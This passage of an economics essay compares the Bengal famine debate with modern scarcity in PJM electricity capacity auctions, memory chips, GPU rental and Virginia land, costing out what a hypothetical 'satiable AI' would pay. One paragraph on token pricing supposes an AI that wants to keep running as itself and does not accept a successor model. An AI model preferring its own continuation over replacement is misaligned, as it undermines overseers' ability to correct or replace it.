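Several critics think Sen greatly underestimated the shortage of rice. The economist Peter Bowbrick argues in *How Sen's Theory Can Cause Famines* (1986) that no group could have eaten enough extra food to make millions go hungry. Feeding three million people a pound a day takes about half a million tons a year, roughly 5% of Bengal's grain, and the rest of the population could plausibly have eaten or stored that much more. But many more people went hungry than died. If a third of the population had lived on half rations, the others would have had to take an extra sixth of the province's grain, which is hard to believe unless much of it was stored.

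The authorities looked for such stores and found few. Ó Gráda describes two searches in the summer of 1943, one a house-to-house inspection of Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah. In the rural districts, officials found a little over 300,000 tons, about 3% of a year's supply, and the government considered almost none of it surplus. Prices also fell less in early 1944 than he would expect if traders had been releasing large hoards.

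The harvest figures are uncertain too. In *Professor Sen's version*, part of the same critique, Bowbrick points out that they came from forecasts, which officials made before the harvest by estimating the area planted and guessing the yield. When statisticians surveyed crops scientifically, their results ranged from 47% to 153% of the official estimates. In an exchange of letters (Tauger and Sen 2011), the historian Mark Tauger adds evidence about the fungus from two research stations, hundreds of miles apart, where rice yields often fell to a tenth of the previous year's. Sen replied that these stations represented two of Bengal's 27 districts, and that he had used corrected figures as well as the forecasts. In a later letter to Tauger, he acknowledged that the corrections had raised the estimates for the whole series of years. The corrections therefore cannot show whether the forecast for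 late 1942 missed unusually heavy damage. An error of that kind could easily be larger than the 13% by which 1943 appears to exceed 1941.

Even if the harvest figures are right, they leave out rice stored from earlier years. *Professor Sen's version* uses the harvest figures to calculate what would have happened to stocks if people had eaten a normal amount every year. In the year to November 1941, they would have used up 2.2 million tons of stored rice. The good year that followed would have replaced only 0.4 million, leaving little to cover a shortfall of 1.6 million tons in 1943. This could explain why the smaller shortfall in 1943 led to famine and the larger one in 1941 didn't. But the starting stock is an arbitrary assumption, and if people ate less than normal in 1941, more rice would have been left. Sen objects that nobody recorded these stocks.

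Ó Gráda concludes that Bengal had a real shortage of uncertain size, which it could have managed in peacetime. He blames the famine mainly on the British government's refusal to divert ships from the war to bring in food. But his regional results partly support the entitlement approach. The west lost the largest share of its crops, but nearly two-thirds of the additional deaths were in the east, and the fall in farm output did not explain differences in mortality between districts.

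The affordability condition holds on either account. A labourer with no rice and 30 rupees cannot buy 2 maunds at 37 rupees each, whether the price rose because others had more money or because there was less rice. A family with enough rice of its own is safe from the price either way. The dispute matters more for what the famine shows about rich buyers. If the harvest collapsed, many people would have gone hungry even without a war boom, and the famine is weaker evidence that competition over price alone can starve people. The clearest sign of the boom's effect is the price rise from 7 to 10 rupees by September 1942, before the cyclone and in a year when rice was unusually plentiful. Some of that rise may have been the usual increase before a harvest, and deaths from starvation were still rare at that point.

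## Electricity: households and data centers on one grid

Most households don't generate their own electricity, so they have to buy it, just as Bengal's labourers had to buy rice. The stakes are much lower, but on one US grid, part of the price of electricity has risen even more than the price of rice did. PJM Interconnection runs that grid, which serves 67 million people in 13 eastern states and Washington, DC. The price of generating capacity at PJM's auctions rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024-2025 to $329.17 for 2026-2027. The firm that monitors the market attributes nearly half of the charges from the last four auctions to data centers.

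### How the capacity auction works

PJM pays power plants for the electricity they generate and also for promising to be available when demand peaks. It buys these promises in its capacity auction:

1. PJM forecasts the highest demand in a year that begins on 1 June, normally about three years ahead. Utilities report the data centers they expect, and PJM adds them to the forecast.
2. It adds a reserve large enough that supply should fall short on no more than one day in ten years.
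3. Owners of power plants offer capacity at a price per megawatt-day, meaning one megawatt kept available for one day. PJM counts each plant at the output it can rely on when the system is under most strain, which is less than the plant's maximum. Large customers can also offer to cut their own use.
4. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and continues until it has enough. It buys slightly less if the price is high.
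5. Every accepted seller receives the same clearing price, although limits on power lines can push the price higher in some areas.
6. The companies that supply homes and businesses pay for capacity roughly in proportion to their customers' demand at peak times, and pass the cost on.

Existing customers pay more when someone else adds demand. Suppose one group of plants offers 100 megawatts at $30 per megawatt per day, another offers 20 at $100, and a third offers 20 at $330. Existing customers need 100 megawatts, so the clearing price is $30 and they pay $3,000 a day.

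Data centers then add 30 megawatts of demand. PJM now needs some of the most expensive plants, and the clearing price rises to $330. The data centers pay $9,900 a day, which more than covers the $5,300 that plant owners asked for to meet the extra demand. Existing customers use no more than before, but their charge still rises elevenfold, to $33,000 a day. Of the $42,900 that all customers pay, $34,600 goes to the plant owners as scarcity rent.

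Paying each plant only the price its owner offered wouldn't help much, because owners of cheap plants would raise their offers to just below the highest offer they expected to be accepted.

Some customers are outside this system because a few utilities meet their requirement with plants they own or have under contract. These utilities committed about 7% of the capacity that PJM secured for 2028-2029. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) notes that suppliers with their own plants or private contracts aren't exposed to the clearing price either. Bengal's sharecroppers were similarly protected from the market price of rice because they ate their own.

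### What a household pays, with and without the cap

A household that adds 2 kilowatts to peak demand needs 0.002 megawatts of capacity. At $28.92 per megawatt-day, this costs 0.002 × 28.92 × 365, or about $21 a year, and at $329.17 it costs about $240. The table shows the same calculation for other years, along with PJM's estimates of what the price would have been without the cap that has applied since 2026-2027.

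| Year of delivery | Clearing price | Yearly charge for 2 kW | Estimated price without cap | Yearly charge without cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018-2019 | $164.77 | $120 | | |
| 2024-2025 | $28.92 | $21 | | |
| 2025-2026 | $269.92 | $197 | | |
| 2026-2027 | $329.17 | $240 | $388.57 | $284 |
| 2027-2028 | $333.44 | $243 | $529.80 | $387 |
| 2028-2029 | $325.00 | $237 | $554.72 | $405 |

These charges are approximate. For 2028-2029, for example, PJM needed only 0.94 megawatts of accredited capacity for each megawatt of forecast demand, which would make the charge about 6% lower. The elevenfold rise also starts from an unusually cheap year, and the price has only doubled since 2018-2019.

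The capacity charge usually reaches households as part of their price per kilowatt-hour. According to Sherman (2026), writing for the Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group, capacity makes up roughly 20% of the supply part of a bill. Customers of the state's two big utilities, one of which is in a neighbouring grid with a similar auction, paid 29% to 50% more for supply in 2026 than two years earlier. Sherman also points out that a town can't protect its residents' bills by blocking a local data center, because the auction covers many states. A data center hundreds of miles away has much the same effect on the price.

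The cap resulted from a complaint by Pennsylvania and an agreement between PJM and the state's governor, Josh Shapiro. It was due to expire after two auctions. According to Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure*, the White House and the region's governors backed a political statement directing PJM to extend it for two more.

PJM estimates that the cap saved customers $13.3 billion in the 2028-2029 auction, reducing charges from $29.7 billion to $16.4 billion, and that without it the auction would have bought only 77 more megawatts. But this estimate uses the offers that owners actually made, and PJM doesn't know what they would have offered without a cap. It also warns that a cap can discourage investment. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* shows that about 810 megawatts went unsold in the previous auction because the owners asked for more than the cap allowed.

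A cap also can't supply capacity that nobody offers. The 2028-2029 auction fell 6,831 megawatts short of PJM's requirement, leaving a reserve of 14.7% instead of 20%. Households pay less than they would have without the cap, but the shortfall makes blackouts more likely for both them and the data centers.

### How much of the rise data centers caused

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates the effect of data centers on auction charges by recalculating the auction results without them. It keeps the sellers' offers, removes data center demand from the forecast and finds the new clearing price. It then attributes the difference between the actual and recalculated charges to data centers. According to American Public Power Association coverage of the July 2024 auction, this is the seventh set of such tests, and the others change different inputs.

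The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, told the trade publication Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the $63.6 billion in charges over four auctions. In the latest auction, they accounted for $6.3 billion of $16.4 billion, which made charges about 62% higher than they would have been without data centers.

The monitor's $29.4 billion figure measures how much more money goes to plant owners. Households pay only part of it, and their part depends on their share of peak demand. The figure also includes what shops and factories pay, and what data centers pay for their own capacity, like the $9,900 in the example.

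Much of the increase comes from data centers that don't exist yet. Utility Dive reports that the monitor attributed $6.5 billion in the December 2025 auction to data centers, including $6.2 billion to ones that hadn't been built. If these never open, the other customers will have paid for capacity that no one needed.

Data centers weren't the only reason for the first big price jump. Synapse Energy Economics' *Drivers of PJM’s Capacity Market Price Surge and the DC Impact* (2025) points to two changes in supply. PJM had adopted a new method for deciding how much capacity each plant counts for, and it had left some plants out of the auction because they were staying open under special contracts. PJM has since included some such plants.

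Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame PJM's own modelling. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in PJM's version cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on data centers and energy, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

Both explanations can be right, even if the amounts they explain overlap. In the example above, removing the data centers would cut total charges by $39,900, while keeping them and adding another 30 megawatts of $30 plants would cut charges by $39,000. Someone could blame either the new demand or the missing plants for over 90% of the bill. When supply is tight, the monitor's method correctly estimates what would happen without data centers, but it doesn't establish that they are the only thing worth changing.

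Another objection is that data centers only brought forward a price increase that would have happened anyway. Brent Nelson of the consultancy Ascend Analytics argues in *Why Blocking New Data Centers May Not Fix PJM's Price Crisis* that other growth in demand would eventually have raised capacity prices just as much, because new plants need high prices to be worth building. This is plausible, but a household that starts paying an extra $219 a year several years early still loses money. High prices also help customers more if new plants follow, and so far few have.

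### A large pool with a slow supply response

The clearing price has been above $260 in four straight auctions, yet new plants and upgrades to existing ones contributed only 774 megawatts to the 2027-2028 auction and 525 to the next. Offers from customers to cut their use also fell. PJM expects summer peak demand to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 in 2030, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a report published by the state of New Jersey. That growth is almost 7 gigawatts a year, about 13 times the new capacity in the latest auction.

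The New Jersey report says that obstacles outside the market prevent developers from building fast enough, and that investment looks unattractive while nobody knows how many data centers will be built or how PJM will change its rules. A high price for one year gives developers little reason to build a plant that must earn money for decades.

Building also takes time. A gas plant typically needs about three years of construction, and getting permits, turbines and a grid connection can add several more. Solar farms and batteries are quicker to build but also have to wait for a connection. PJM used to hold its auctions more than three years ahead, which gave developers some time to respond. It held the December 2025 auction only about 18 months ahead, and the latest one about 23 months ahead. The first very high price came in July 2024, so a developer who reacted to it immediately might not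 have a gas plant running until 2028 or later. The supply response could still be large, but customers will have paid high prices for years by then.

The grid can supply much more power than people's basic needs require. PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) gives a forecast peak demand of about 166 gigawatts. With the best technology, a decent life requires 485 watts per person. That comes to about 32 gigawatts for everyone in the region, a fifth of the forecast peak, even if all the energy were electric. People would need more on a very hot or cold day, but the grid could still cover their needs comfortably.

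However, PJM doesn't set aside the first 32 gigawatts for basic needs. A kilowatt that keeps an elderly person cool costs the same as one that runs a server. For most households, another $219 a year is unpleasant but affordable. Households that can't spare $219 are past their cutoff price and have to use less, cut other essentials or fall behind on their bills. A satiable AI that bought its own power on this grid would pay the same price per kilowatt. Its bill would be small because it needs little, but would rise by the same percentage as everyone else's.

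### When new customers make electricity cheaper

New demand can also lower bills, because much of the cost of a grid is fixed. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its network and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so network costs are 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If data centers raise sales to 12 billion and the network needs no expansion, the cost falls to 8.3 cents. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year saves $167. If serving the data centers requires another $200 million a year of network spending, the saving disappears, and any spending beyond that raises bills.

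Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found evidence of this effect when they compared US states between 2019 and 2024. Average electricity prices tended to rise less, or to fall after inflation, in states where demand grew faster. This is good evidence that growing demand doesn't always hurt other customers. But the study period ended before PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025, and PJM had plenty of capacity for most of that period. The average price across all customers can also fall when large users on cheap rates buy a bigger share of the electricity, even if households pay the same as before.

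Spreading network costs lowers the delivery charge on a household's bill, while a tight capacity market raises the supply charge. In the example, the $167 saving would offset most of the $219 increase in capacity costs, but only if the data centers needed no new power lines. Growth is most likely to help households where both the network and the power plants have spare capacity.

Capacity is also only part of the cost of wholesale power in PJM. Its share rose from 6.5% in 2024 to about 16% in 2025, Utility Dive reports. The elevenfold rise in capacity prices therefore does not raise bills elevenfold, and bills can also rise for other reasons, including fuel prices and the cost of old networks.

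### Changing who pays and who waits

Most proposed remedies change how electricity is allocated rather than how much is available. The simplest is a separate tariff for very large users. In 2025, for example, Ohio's regulator approved a tariff that requires new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. This protects other customers from paying for power lines that a cancelled project no longer needs. It also discourages developers from reserving power in several places for one project.

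This kind of tariff doesn't change PJM's clearing price. In the earlier example, the data centers already paid the full market price for everything they used, and existing customers still paid $30,000 a day more. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. Bowring says they can't keep this promise under PJM's current rules, however willing they are to pay.

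Bowring wants data centers to contract for their own generation. For those that can't, PJM would hold a separate auction with 15-year contracts. In the example, existing customers would go back to paying $3,000 a day, and the data centers would still pay $9,900. The plants' owners would lose the extra amount that existing customers had been paying.

The separation works only if the data centers' capacity is new. If they bought 30 of the 100 megawatts that cost $30, existing customers would have to replace that power with output from more expensive plants, and the price would be $330 again. A contract with an existing nuclear plant, for instance, secures a data center's supply without adding capacity to the pool. The monitor has therefore recommended that new data centers bring new generation.

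Another option is interruptible supply. A data center could connect without waiting for new plants if it agreed to reduce its use, or switch to its own batteries and generators, whenever the grid ran short. PJM wouldn't have to buy capacity for it, so in the example the price would stay at $30. The data center would still have electricity for most of the year. This arrangement suits work that can wait a few hours, such as some AI training, better than services people use at all times of day.

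PJM has had trouble turning this idea into a rule. It dropped an early version after wide opposition from companies and other groups involved, Utility Dive reports. A later plan would have let PJM cut power to large users that lacked matching new generation. In October 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets, rejected most of that plan, saying it intruded on the states' authority and appeared to discriminate (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM proposed studying new power plants and new large users together in a one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

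### The backstop and the December 2026 auction

PJM also plans a one-time "backstop" purchase of new capacity on long contracts, and it wants the large users who need that capacity to bear most of the cost. A 15-year contract gives a developer far more certainty than an annual auction. But PJM charges utilities and other suppliers, and state regulators influence how those companies divide the cost among their customers. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) notes that the plan therefore depends on states to keep the cost from shifting to households.

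PJM had intended to start accepting offers on 30 September 2026. FERC approved only part of the plan, mainly because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed it. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) gives 1 March 2027 as the new target start date.

By then PJM may need much less than the roughly 6,800 megawatts it first aimed to buy, because utilities have since lowered their forecasts for large users. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think the purchase could shrink to as little as 630 megawatts (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If it shrinks that far, over 90% of the apparent shortage will have come from demand that utilities no longer expect in time. The earlier forecasts had already helped set the prices that households pay until May 2029.

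The same uncertainty affects the next regular auction, for 2029-2030, which PJM has scheduled for 9 December 2026. In late November, consumer advocates from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio asked FERC to postpone it and to order a separate auction for data centers, warning that FERC might be unable to undo the results later. The market monitor had also called for a delay. According to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026), PJM replied that the change was too sweeping for an emergency request made less than two weeks before the auction, that forecasts are always uncertain and that the price cap protects customers. As of 2 December, PJM still intended to go ahead.

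## Memory chips: the shortage of 2025 and 2026

Laptops, phones and AI servers use different memory chips, but they compete for supply because the same factories make nearly all of those chips. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that sales of DRAM, the memory that holds what a computer is currently using, reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* attributes almost all of the growth to higher prices.

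### Why a phone competes with a server

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron took 87% of that revenue, based on the market shares in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). They make memory on wafers, thin discs of silicon that they later cut into chips. They choose what to make from each wafer, such as ordinary memory or high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of chips that sit right beside an AI processor.

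A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, according to a Micron executive cited in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026). A factory that shifts enough wafers to make 10 more gigabytes of HBM gives up about 30 gigabytes of ordinary memory that could have gone into phones and laptops.

By late 2026 AI companies were also buying huge amounts of ordinary memory, though Rojas treats this shift as the whole cause of the shortage. *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that HBM revenue nearly doubled in a year, while revenue rose 500% for DDR, the type in PCs and most servers, and nearly 400% for LPDDR, the type in phones. It cites Counterpoint's explanation that AI agents do much of their work on general-purpose processors, which need ordinary memory. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin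 servers, each of these processors comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, more than 90 times as much as a laptop with 16 gigabytes.

Prices also suggest that HBM and ordinary DRAM share a single pool of manufacturing capacity. DRAM of all kinds averaged $1.90 per gigabit (an eighth of a gigabyte) in the third quarter, and a Counterpoint director expected the newest HBM to approach $4. HBM uses three times the wafer capacity per gigabit, so it would have to sell for roughly $5.70 to bring in as much revenue per wafer. A manufacturer therefore has little reason to make more HBM unless its price rises too. ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reports that analysts expected HBM prices to rise sharply, following the rise in ordinary DRAM prices.

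### How far prices rose

Shipments of DRAM, measured in bits, grew by about 4% from the second quarter to the third, according to the Chinese outlet 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026). This can't be compared directly with the 369% rise in revenue, which is over a year. According to the research firm TrendForce, revenue grew 24.5% from the second quarter to the third. Together, the two quarterly figures imply that the average price rose by about 20% in three months.

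Over one year, revenue from NAND, the chips that store files, rose about 400%, while the number of bits shipped rose 14%, according to *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026). Each bit therefore cost about 4.4 times as much as a year before.

The contract price of a common 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory needs eight of these chips, so the price of its memory rose from about $70 to $384. Older chips became more expensive too. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip reached $27.50 in October 2026, its nineteenth monthly rise in a row. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch* (2026) describes a computer shop in Hong Kong that pinned articles about the shortage beside its price list for confused customers.

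Much of the extra money is scarcity rent, since the manufacturers sell only slightly more than before. Samsung made an operating profit of about $80 billion in the third quarter. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* forecasts that the big three will earn about $1.7 trillion from DRAM between 2026 and 2028.

### Who went without

Shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20%. The cheapest devices were affected most, because memory makes up more of their cost. Suppose two phones contain the same memory, which cost $25 before the shortage. The other parts cost $75 in the basic phone and $475 in the expensive one. If memory quadruples in price, the cost of making the basic phone rises 75%, from $100 to $175, while the cost of making the expensive one rises 15%, from $500 to $575.

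Memory would then be 57% of the basic phone's cost. Memory and storage now make up about 60% of the cost of making a real entry-level phone, according to a Chinese report relayed by Lilly (2026) in *Could AI Memory Demand Wipe Out Budget Phones?*. The same report forecasts that phones under 1,500 yuan, a little over $200, will become hard to find in 2027. *AI memory crunch hits smartphones and PCs, splitting winners from losers* (Li, 2026) reports that makers that depend on cheap devices are falling further behind premium brands.

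Suppose two people each want only the basic phone, but one has $150 to spend and the other has $600. Leaving aside taxes and profit, the first can't afford the phone once its memory costs more than $75, while the second can pay up to $525 for the same memory. Both have the same needs, so the first goes without only because they have less money.

The largest buyers also have better contracts. TrendForce estimates that price ceilings in long-term agreements now cover nearly half of the DRAM ordered. After signing such agreements, North American cloud companies ordered even more server memory, and these additional orders were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter. A buyer with a price ceiling can therefore help push up the price that everyone else pays.

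Smaller buyers can hardly refuse higher prices, because the manufacturers decide who gets the limited output. Evertiq (2026) reported in February that cloud companies cared most about securing supply and accepted higher prices, so other buyers were likely to do the same to keep their allocation. TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 90% to 95% in that quarter. Samsung makes its own memory, but its phone and network division still reported an operating loss in the quarter when the company as a whole made a record profit.

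Fewer people lost something they needed than the fall in shipments suggests, because someone who already owns a working laptop can keep it another year. The shortage hurts people whose laptop breaks and people buying their first phone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's limited DRAM is in personal computers. He later said that people had taken the remark out of context and that he wanted everyone to have plenty of memory. But the memory in a laptop stays off the market unless its owner chooses to sell it.

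### When supply will catch up

Manufacturers can get somewhat more memory from existing factories by switching to newer processes that fit more bits on each wafer. Smaller companies such as Nanya and Winbond are also filling gaps in the supply of older types of chip. But at 4% a quarter, output would grow by only about 17% a year.

Increasing output faster requires new factories, which take years to plan, permit and build. A company must also expect demand to last before it builds, since the memory market has often swung between shortage and glut, and a factory begun when prices peak might open after they have fallen. Long-term agreements reduce that risk for manufacturers, but they also commit output that other buyers might have bought.

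Samsung's chief financial officer said in July 2026 that the shortage would probably deepen in 2027 and that supply would stay tight through 2028. Manufacturers may exaggerate shortages because they benefit when anxious customers sign long contracts, but independent forecasts are similar or worse. Counterpoint expects the main new factories to start producing in 2028, and the consultancy Deloitte expects no meaningful new capacity until 2029 or 2030.

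Prices could stop rising before then. TrendForce forecast an increase of 10% to 15% for ordinary DRAM in the last quarter of 2026, partly because makers of PCs and phones were near the limit of what they could pay. If so, demand is falling because poorer buyers are dropping out, which slows the price increases without giving those buyers any more memory.

The cloud companies can't absorb such increases forever either. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (August 2026) estimated that memory and storage would take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending grew by half. Those forecasts imply that spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9%.

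### What a satiable AI would pay

A satiable AI that runs on its own hardware needs memory to hold its model and a processor to run it. If the model takes up 64 gigabytes, the memory costs about $970 at the recent average DRAM price, compared with about $130 when a gigabit cost 25 cents. Spread over five years, even the higher price is only 53 cents a day. An AI that had bought its memory in early 2025 would hardly be affected by the shortage until the hardware wore out.

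Renting a processor costs far more. In late November 2026, an hour on an H100, an older Nvidia AI processor, cost $2.95, while an hour on the newer B200 and B300 cost $9.52 and $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, an AI that used one H100 around the clock would pay about $71 a day. Quotes vary a lot. In mid-October, an index of actual deals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

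These prices have been rising. In July 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *why compute might get 10x more expensive* that the spot price, which is the price of renting processors at short notice, was 40% higher than in February. Large buyers who need security and scale pay more. Google reportedly rents 110,000 processors from SpaceX for $900 million a month, or about $11 an hour each, roughly double the spot price.

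Meanwhile, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. It attributes a factor of about three to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Over the same period, running the best available models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because those models were larger and did more reasoning. An agent that always wants the best model therefore needs more processor time as the rent for it rises, while an agent content with today's ability needs less, which helps offset the higher rent.

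The daily cost is the hourly price times the hours needed. If the price rises by a factor r in a year and the hours fall by a factor g, the cost is multiplied by r/g, so it falls whenever g is larger than r. A 40% rise in five months, if it continued, would make r about 2.2. If g were 3, the AI would need eight hours a day instead of 24, at about $6.60 an hour, and its daily cost would fall from $71 to $53.

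Patel expects rents to rise much further, perhaps tenfold, because smarter models can earn more on the same processor. If rents rose tenfold at once and then stayed there, while algorithms improved threefold a year, the AI's bill would return to its starting point after about two years and one month. Until then, the AI would need savings, a fixed-price contract or its own processor.

### Paying by the token

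An AI that needs 10 million tokens of input and 1 million tokens of output a day could also buy model use from a developer, which charges by the token. In June 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, at a fifth of the price of GPT-5.5, its flagship from eleven weeks earlier. On 30 July, OpenAI cut Luna's price by another 80%, according to Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*.

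| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $30.00 | $80.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna at launch | $1.00 | $6.00 | $16.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna after the cut | $0.20 | $1.20 | $3.20 |

The 25-fold fall applies only to work that Luna does as well as GPT-5.5. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares the two on 23 benchmarks. Luna does better on 9 and worse on 14, and it recalls details in long documents only half as well. Luna compares more favorably with GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship a year earlier. It scores 92.9% on a well-known coding test on which GPT-5 scored 74.9% in August 2025.

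Some of the saving may also be temporary. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that AI companies' costs exceed what they can charge. If investors are paying part of the AI's bill, the bill could rise when they stop.

Broader measurements of the trend disagree. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that AI was getting 13 times cheaper each year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a fall of only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no fall from January 2026 onwards, and couldn't establish that completing a task had become cheaper. Zhu's index averages over the whole market, whereas Epoch's estimate follows the cheapest way to get a given result, which is closer to what a satiable buyer would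 look for. Zhu's estimate also stops in July 2026, and OpenAI made its cut on 30 July. Still, the pause in early 2026 shows that a buyer can't count on savings every few months.

Almost all of Zhu's price decline comes from new models. Prices for models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. A company that wants a translation can switch to whichever model is cheapest, but an AI that wants to keep running as itself may be unable to, because the cheaper model is a different system and might have different goals. Being content with today's ability therefore protects a satiable AI from rising costs only if it also accepts having a successor do the work. An AI that doesn't accept this would still benefit from better software for running its own model and from occasional price cuts like Luna's, but rising rents could easily outweigh those savings.

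### Whether compute stays scarce

The supply of AI computing power responds to high prices much faster than the supply of memory as a whole. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, and capacity for running AI agents by a factor of 4.6. If computing capacity kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year for three years, an agent whose needs stayed fixed at a thousandth of today's capacity would need less than one part in 17,000 of the total. Rents for computing power still rose in 2026 because demand grew even faster. Some of the new capacity also left less memory for phones and PCs, because it used chips from factories that could have supplied them.

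Growth at that rate may not last. According to Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, in an interview summarized in 2ooks' *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), the eventual limit is the supply of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. ASML, the only maker, produces about 70 a year and could reach about 100 by 2030. Patel estimates that each gigawatt of AI data centers requires 3.5 machines. Even if all of them were used for AI chips, ASML's output would support only about 20 gigawatts of new capacity a year now and about 29 by 2030.

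The shortage limits how fast the pool of compute grows, but the pool still grows, unlike the supply of land. Each year's machines add to those already working, and better chips get more computation from every watt. But a larger pool doesn't guarantee a low price. Suppose an H100 could do the work of a software engineer who earns $250,000 a year. Running all year, it would do work worth about $29 an hour, ten times its current rent. The rent would approach that figure only while such work remained plentiful and processors remained scarce. If builders could add processors until the most valuable work ran out, competition would push the rent back toward the cost of making and powering a processor. Whether growth-maximizing agents would ever run out of valuable work is a question for the economic models.

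A satiable AI may be able to avoid the rental market. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models of any kind. An AI willing to accept that lag and hand its work to a smaller model could buy one card and stop paying rent. It would still have to buy electricity, and the card contains memory from the same factories, so it would cost more during the shortage than before.

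## Land and copper: data centers beside homes and farms

The supply of land in northern Virginia is fixed, unlike the supply of memory chips, which factories can eventually increase. Loudoun and Prince William counties, west of Washington, DC, hold much of the world's largest cluster of data centers. Developers there pay millions of dollars an acre for sites that could have held houses, although data centers cover only about 3% of Loudoun.

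### What an acre sells for

| Buyer and county | Acres | Price per acre | Seller's earlier cost per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Prince William, 2025 | 189 | $3.7 million | about $0.19 million |
| SDC Capital Partners, Loudoun, 2025 | 97 | $6.3 million | about $0.59 million |
| Microsoft, Prince William, 2024 | 124 | $3.75 million | |
| Amazon, university campus in Loudoun (agreed) | 120 | $3.5 million | |

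The sale prices come from *Servers Over Shelter*, an article by the National Association of Home Builders. It compares them with median land prices of $125,000 an acre in Loudoun and $93,750 in Prince William. Each median covers the whole county, so it doesn't show what a builder would have bid for the same sites.

Comparing the sale prices with the sellers' own costs is more useful. Amazon bought from a home builder, Stanley Martin, which had spent $51 million assembling a 270-acre site, according to The Real Deal's *Amazon drops historic sum on Virginia data center site* (2025). SDC's seller had paid $57 million, according to Connect CRE's *JK Holdings Sells Leesburg Land to Data Center Investor for $615M*. If those sums covered each entire site, the price per acre rose about twentyfold for Amazon's site and elevenfold for SDC's. Much of the increase came from legal permission to build.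 Stanley Martin had the land rezoned for data centers and three electrical substations before selling it, and SDC's site already had approval for five data centers.

A builder can't pay more for land than home buyers will cover. Suppose a builder puts four houses on an acre and sells each for $750,000, the median price of a northern Virginia home in 2025. At $3.7 million an acre, the land would cost $925,000 per house. With 50 apartments on the acre, the land would cost $74,000 per apartment, which is expensive but possibly workable. Data center developers can therefore outbid builders of houses much more easily than builders of apartments, and the county decides how many homes an acre may hold.

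Data centers have clearly displaced some planned homes. Parker reports in *Big Tech Is Buying Up America’s Land—and Home Builders Can’t Compete* (2026) that one owner with the right to build 250 more homes sold to a data center developer for $31 million. Another sold a Loudoun site once planned for 800 homes at more than $2 million an acre. Together, these 1,050 homes equal about 1.4% of the region's estimated shortage of 75,000. Stanley Martin's chief executive told Parker that there is "very little overlap" between the places where housing and data centers will go. He has an interest in saying so, and his company had just sold one of the sites.

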